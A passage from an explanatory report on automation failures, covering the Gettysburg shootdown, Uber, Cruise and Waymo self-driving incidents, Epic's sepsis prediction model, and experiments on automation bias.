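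The crew had also had little chance to practise working with the rest of the group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. It took no part in planning that day's strikes, and the air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. An official of the group told investigators that a two-day joint exercise had been too short to learn from mistakes. The habits that make a carrier's flight deck reliable depend on constant training together, and they evidently did not extend to a cruiser that spent most of its time away from the group.

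The investigators held Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible. They found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, that the captain had lost awareness of the situation, and that the crew could not help the captain regain it. They also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the accident. Vice Adm. George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. Most of the weaknesses were known or discoverable beforehand, which favours high-reliability theory. But they coincided with a helicopter landing, a faulty radar plane and an early enemy response on the same night, much as Perrow would have predicted.

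The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy's conclusion therefore puts responsibility on one officer for a shot that a fault in the fleet's software had made more likely. *Machine Failing* found the same emphasis in the official 1988 report on the Vincennes, which refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that built Aegis.

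## The Uber test-car death in 2018 and the robotaxis that followed

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to overrule its computer, compared with about a minute for a Patriot crew. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system and employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's record of what the software detected and planned up to impact.

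### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and usually inferred a goal from the class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it. The software combined this goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path.

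Two design decisions made the software's predictions unreliable. The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle in the dark, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk, and the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
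|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
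| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to collect a few new positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking, and by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked.

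The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Uber had not designed it to assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Yet Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers for such encounters.

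The classifications were unstable because recognising objects is hard, and Uber could not have expected them to be perfect. But engineers had decided how a change in classification would affect an object's predicted path, and a reviewer could have questioned that decision without any test data.

### The braking delay and the disabled brakes

The system's emergency rules applied once it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because the system raised false alarms, which could have made the car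 brake or swerve violently for no reason.

After the delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

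A rough calculation suggests that full braking without the delay might have stopped the car just in time, or at least made the impact much slower. A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, not counting the moment that real brakes take to reach full force. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 27 metres, so the software treated the collision as unavoidable.

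The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, had similar findings on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking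 commands would take priority. The incompatibility was therefore an engineering problem the companies could have solved before testing on public roads.

### The driver and the company

The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone throughout the trip and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On the previous lap, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

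The car's cameras exaggerated the darkness, so Herzberg seems almost invisible in the footage until two seconds before impact. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer in the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes.

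The investigators described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a form of automation bias in which people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. But watching a show for a whole trip also deliberately broke the company's rules, and not every driver did it.

Uber could have found out which drivers were using their phones. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Finding that many violations in so few checks should have suggested that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given the driver a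 performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber had also put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. This removed someone who could help watch the road and whose presence discouraged the driver from watching television.

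At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. These gaps help explain why it relied so heavily on the driver. Uber had the software delay braking because it expected the driver to step in, turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, and removed the second person from the car. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left an inattentive driver as the last protection against software that Uber knew was unfinished. Nobody outside the company had to review the arrangement. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, and safety reports to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), were voluntary.

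Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had put a second person back in the car, set up a safety department, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is evidence that Uber had corrected these faults, but it is weaker evidence that the car would avoid other crashes, because engineers who know exactly how an accident happened can usually write software that avoids it.

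### Why test driving cannot settle safety

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a lap. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. This seemingly reassuring record could omit dangerous software faults, because safety drivers were there to take over in time to prevent a crash.

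Even a perfect record over a much longer distance would have proved little about deaths. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were then suffering 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, the distance is

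3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a death. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of N events is roughly 1.96/√N. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

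Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so fewer than four million injury-free miles could show a rate no worse than that. Test driving can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes long before it can about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling their cars. Their calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but developers update the software many times over such distances.

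### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing a street, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

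Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they would not block traffic. That makes sense after a minor collision with another car, but the software had wrongly classified this impact as a side collision. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs remained visible to one of the side cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. The design did not adequately account for a person trapped under the car, whereas a human driver who had just hit someone would have known to stay stopped and check.

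In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the change had lowered the rate. Cruise said that the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October, but the software was never tested in regular service. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It resumed testing in 2024 with people at the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

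Cruise's first report of the crash to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. The omission matters beyond Cruise because regulators and researchers depend on companies' own crash reports.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its school-bus failures resemble the Cruise case in that the cars often stopped correctly and then moved when they should have stayed still. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its signals and to remain stopped. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the violation.

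*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests an update introduced the fault. NHTSA began investigating in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* adds that the Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA of 19 incidents, five of them after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that it was updating the software.

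Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, and it refused to suspend service in school districts. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Austin recorded another violation, its 20th, on 1 December. Waymo filed the formal recall nine days later, for the repair it had already made in November.

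That month Waymo tested its software with the district's buses, but the violations continued. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, puts the total at 24 by mid-January. By these counts, Austin recorded 14 violations in roughly the first 11 weeks of the school year and another 10 in the ten weeks after Waymo's assurance, which included the Christmas holiday. The numbers are small and not adjusted for changes in how many Waymo cars were on the road, but they give little sign that the update worked at first.

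One of the January incidents shows why a software update might not be enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car correctly stopped, before any other vehicle did, and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person Waymo's cars can contact when a situation is unclear. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Waymo's tests would have missed this kind of failure if they examined only the software.

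Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally. Waymo could therefore be right that its cars are better than human drivers at this task, even though they were still breaking the law. But, as with Patriot, a fault in Waymo's software or in its instructions to assistants can affect the whole fleet.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the regulator's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. This is limited evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo's cars had driven with the faulty software for about three months and with later versions for almost a year. A fair comparison would use the number of incidents per encounter with a school bus, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It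 Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that even the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which may mean that a later change worked, although schools were closed for part of that time.

### Waymo's crash record

Even so, the crash evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers. Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

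| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Chance could not plausibly explain this gap, because three crashes would be hard to reconcile with a true average above about nine. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent. The smallest difference, 48%, was in rear-end collisions, which include crashes where another driver runs into the Waymo.

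Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police reports and official mileage estimates, and exclude motorways. Human drivers crash more often in busy districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

The largest adjustment is for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. This raises human drivers' injury-crash rate and so favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries in this way.

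The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, and some drive old cars. Crashing less than they do is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million Waymo miles, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property damage claims. Waymo's taxis also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag deployments is similar.

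*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures for human drivers come from the same cities, so the comparison is reasonable for those conditions, but it provides little evidence of how the cars would perform in snow, on country roads or in a city new to Waymo. Waymo's researchers developed the method, although they published it in peer-reviewed journals and released the data so that others can repeat the calculations. Waymo argues that the reporting rules are strict and that NHTSA can investigate gaps, but Cruise was subject to the same rules when it left out the dragging.

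Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions in the school-bus incidents (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*), so they do not affect the crash rates. A safety record can be excellent on average over 271 million miles and still show little about how the cars behave in the few moments when a child is crossing in front of a bus.

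Deaths remain the hardest outcome to compare. Waymo's total distance is now almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumed no deaths and used the average death rate for all American roads. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries.

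## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse than its maker reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is hard to tell whether a patient has it and when it began, because its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality, while CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* puts the drop in survival at up to 8% an hour. An alarm that found these patients before the staff did could therefore save many lives.

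### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems makes software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. It held 42% of the US market for acute-care hospitals in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software.

The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction formula. Each item it takes from the record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory result or a drug order, is a number x with a fixed weight b. The formula adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

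risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Epic set the weights using pooled data from three health organisations. The software shows the result as a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 20 minutes, and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

By June 2021, when the first independent validation appeared, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model. Their information about its accuracy came mostly from Epic's own documents and from results Epic had reported with some of the health systems using it.

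### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran that validation on their own hospital's records and published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

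The main result was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and its joint results. Far fewer than 63% of the model's alerts were correct, although Tech Brew (2021) misread the AUC to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time.

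At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that works out as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model gave no alert for two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and staff would have had to check about eight alerts to find one real case (a positive predictive value of 12%). Clinicians had already recognised most of the 22 cases per 1,000 stays that the model caught. It caught only about five cases per 1,000 stays that clinicians had missed, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

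Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was fairly low, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have caught fewer than 22 of the 66 cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't account for the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic rejected the charge of secrecy too, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. But this access was for Epic's customers, and the researchers had complained about performance documents that stayed confidential and had no peer review.

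The Michigan result was close to typical, which suggests that Michigan was not an unusually hard place to predict sepsis. The average AUC in the meta-analysis that TechTarget reports was 0.65, and published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer, and more patients with several illnesses, which is an example of distribution shift between hospitals.

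### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and do not capture what matters to patients. The Michigan researchers also objected that Epic had in effect dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians acted on it, which trained the model to predict the doctors' response to the illness.

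The inputs made this worse because they included orders for antibiotics. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the score, and an alert appears at 12.20. At one o'clock the patient's results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation counts this as a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information that comes from the answer. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink had the same fault.

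In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers scored the model three times, each time counting only the predictions made before a certain point.

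| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first such order, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that saw only the first row could reasonably have thought the model was good. In the last row, which covers the period when a warning would be most useful, the alerts were right about as often as random picks of patients would have been.

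Leakage does not account for all of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Records also contain less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the Epic model's decline could therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and its reliance on clinicians' decisions might explain the rest. Doctors also sometimes order lactate tests as a routine precaution, so an order does not prove that they had recognised sepsis. For a hospital deciding whether to use the alarm, though, the cause matters less than the fact that it gave no useful warning before clinicians acted.

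### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Its formula combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic now recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients before use. It depends less on antibiotic orders, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among its inputs, so some leakage remains possible.

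*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own data. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

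| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis began | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The second version is a real improvement. The first version ran unseen in the background on the same patients. Its AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84, and it did worse than the second at every site and threshold. The second version's AUC also barely fell when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, the test the first version had failed.

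False alarms remain common. Depending on the health system, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 separate alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but that does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Hospitals also cannot simply copy one another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, but the threshold that caught the same share at Emory was 37.

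Some features of the evaluation may have made the model look better than it is. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the study had counted them as missed, the share of cases caught there would have been about 42% instead of 60%. The definition of sepsis also required both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody noticed or treated would count as not having it, even though the software is meant to find such patients.

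Alerts could also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then confirmed the alert. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to the new model, which suggests that any such effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the second version on 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and found an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

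These AUCs are high partly because in 68% of the visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and most such patients are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three tested. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits by the Sepsis-3 definition but in 1.2% by the one US hospitals use for quality reporting.

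Even a correct and early alert may come later than doctors would like. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the revised model's median warning came 1.9 hours before that point. The comparison slightly favors the clinicians, because people reading a case summary in a sepsis survey are already thinking about sepsis. In the hospitals, the model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

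Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the meta-analysis of its tools concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system validation of the new one. That is a fair answer about the new model, but many organisations still used the old one. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues in August 2025, more than 100 organisations used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

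### Whether alarms help patients

Accuracy figures do not measure whether patients do better. In a randomised study of the first Epic model in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland, patients whose doctors and pharmacists received its alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert can speed up treatment that a doctor already has in mind, so a model may be useful even if it rarely detects sepsis before the doctor does. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

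Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which has better reported outcomes. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points (about 19%) lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours also had less severe organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

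This study addressed a more useful question than the early evaluations of Epic's model. It measured deaths instead of AUC and included only alerts that came before antibiotics, which removes the most obvious form of leakage. But it did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow confirmation. A doctor who confirms an alert quickly may also have more time for the patient or be seeing clearer symptoms, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for these differences. The result is good evidence that responding quickly to these alerts is associated with better outcomes, but weaker evidence that the software caused them.

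The two systems also differed in how staff used them. TREWS prompts a clinician to assess the alert, and its developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers this a major reason for TREWS's better results, but notes other differences in the systems' training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Low accuracy and a heavy workload may each explain some of that.

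*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital that adopted TREWS, notes that the hospital's earlier alarm was a simple rule rather than Epic's model. A pop-up appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ failure. Alarms of this general kind may still help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them, though hospitals often make other improvements to sepsis care when they install an alert.

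### What US rules require

US rules did not require an outside test of the first Epic model before hospitals used it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Epic released the model without FDA clearance. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treated software as a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. Such guidance sets out the agency's view of the law and is not binding.

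The FDA now puts software that it regulates as a sepsis-prediction device in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A company can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA reviews evidence that the company supplies, so a product can be cleared without an independent test.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a device from Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the Johns Hopkins work, by comparing it with an earlier product called Sepsis ImmunoScore. ImmunoScore gives a single score for patients in whom a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture (FDA, 2026). Bayesian Health's device monitors adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Company officials told CIDRAP that it is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. Its 115 inputs include medications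 and requests for specialist consultations, which can reflect a clinician's suspicion. The claim may still be true, but testing it requires counting only the alerts that came before clinicians acted.

Clearance also doesn't show how well a device will work in a particular hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a sepsis model on its own patients, and note that many install such tools without testing them this way.

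## Experiments on how people use a machine's advice

Testing a sepsis model on a hospital's own patients can show how often its alarms are right, but not how doctors will respond to the wrong ones. People usually argue that decision-support systems are safe because a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people a task and a machine's advice, making some of the advice wrong on purpose, and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

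Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Nearly all the experiments below measure errors of commission, because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people repeat it. Errors of omission may matter just as much in practice. The first Epic model gave no alert for two thirds of the Michigan patients with sepsis, and nobody knows how many of those patients doctors overlooked as a result.

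### Friend or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, got a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

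The researchers also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. However, the estimate for the highest scores is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

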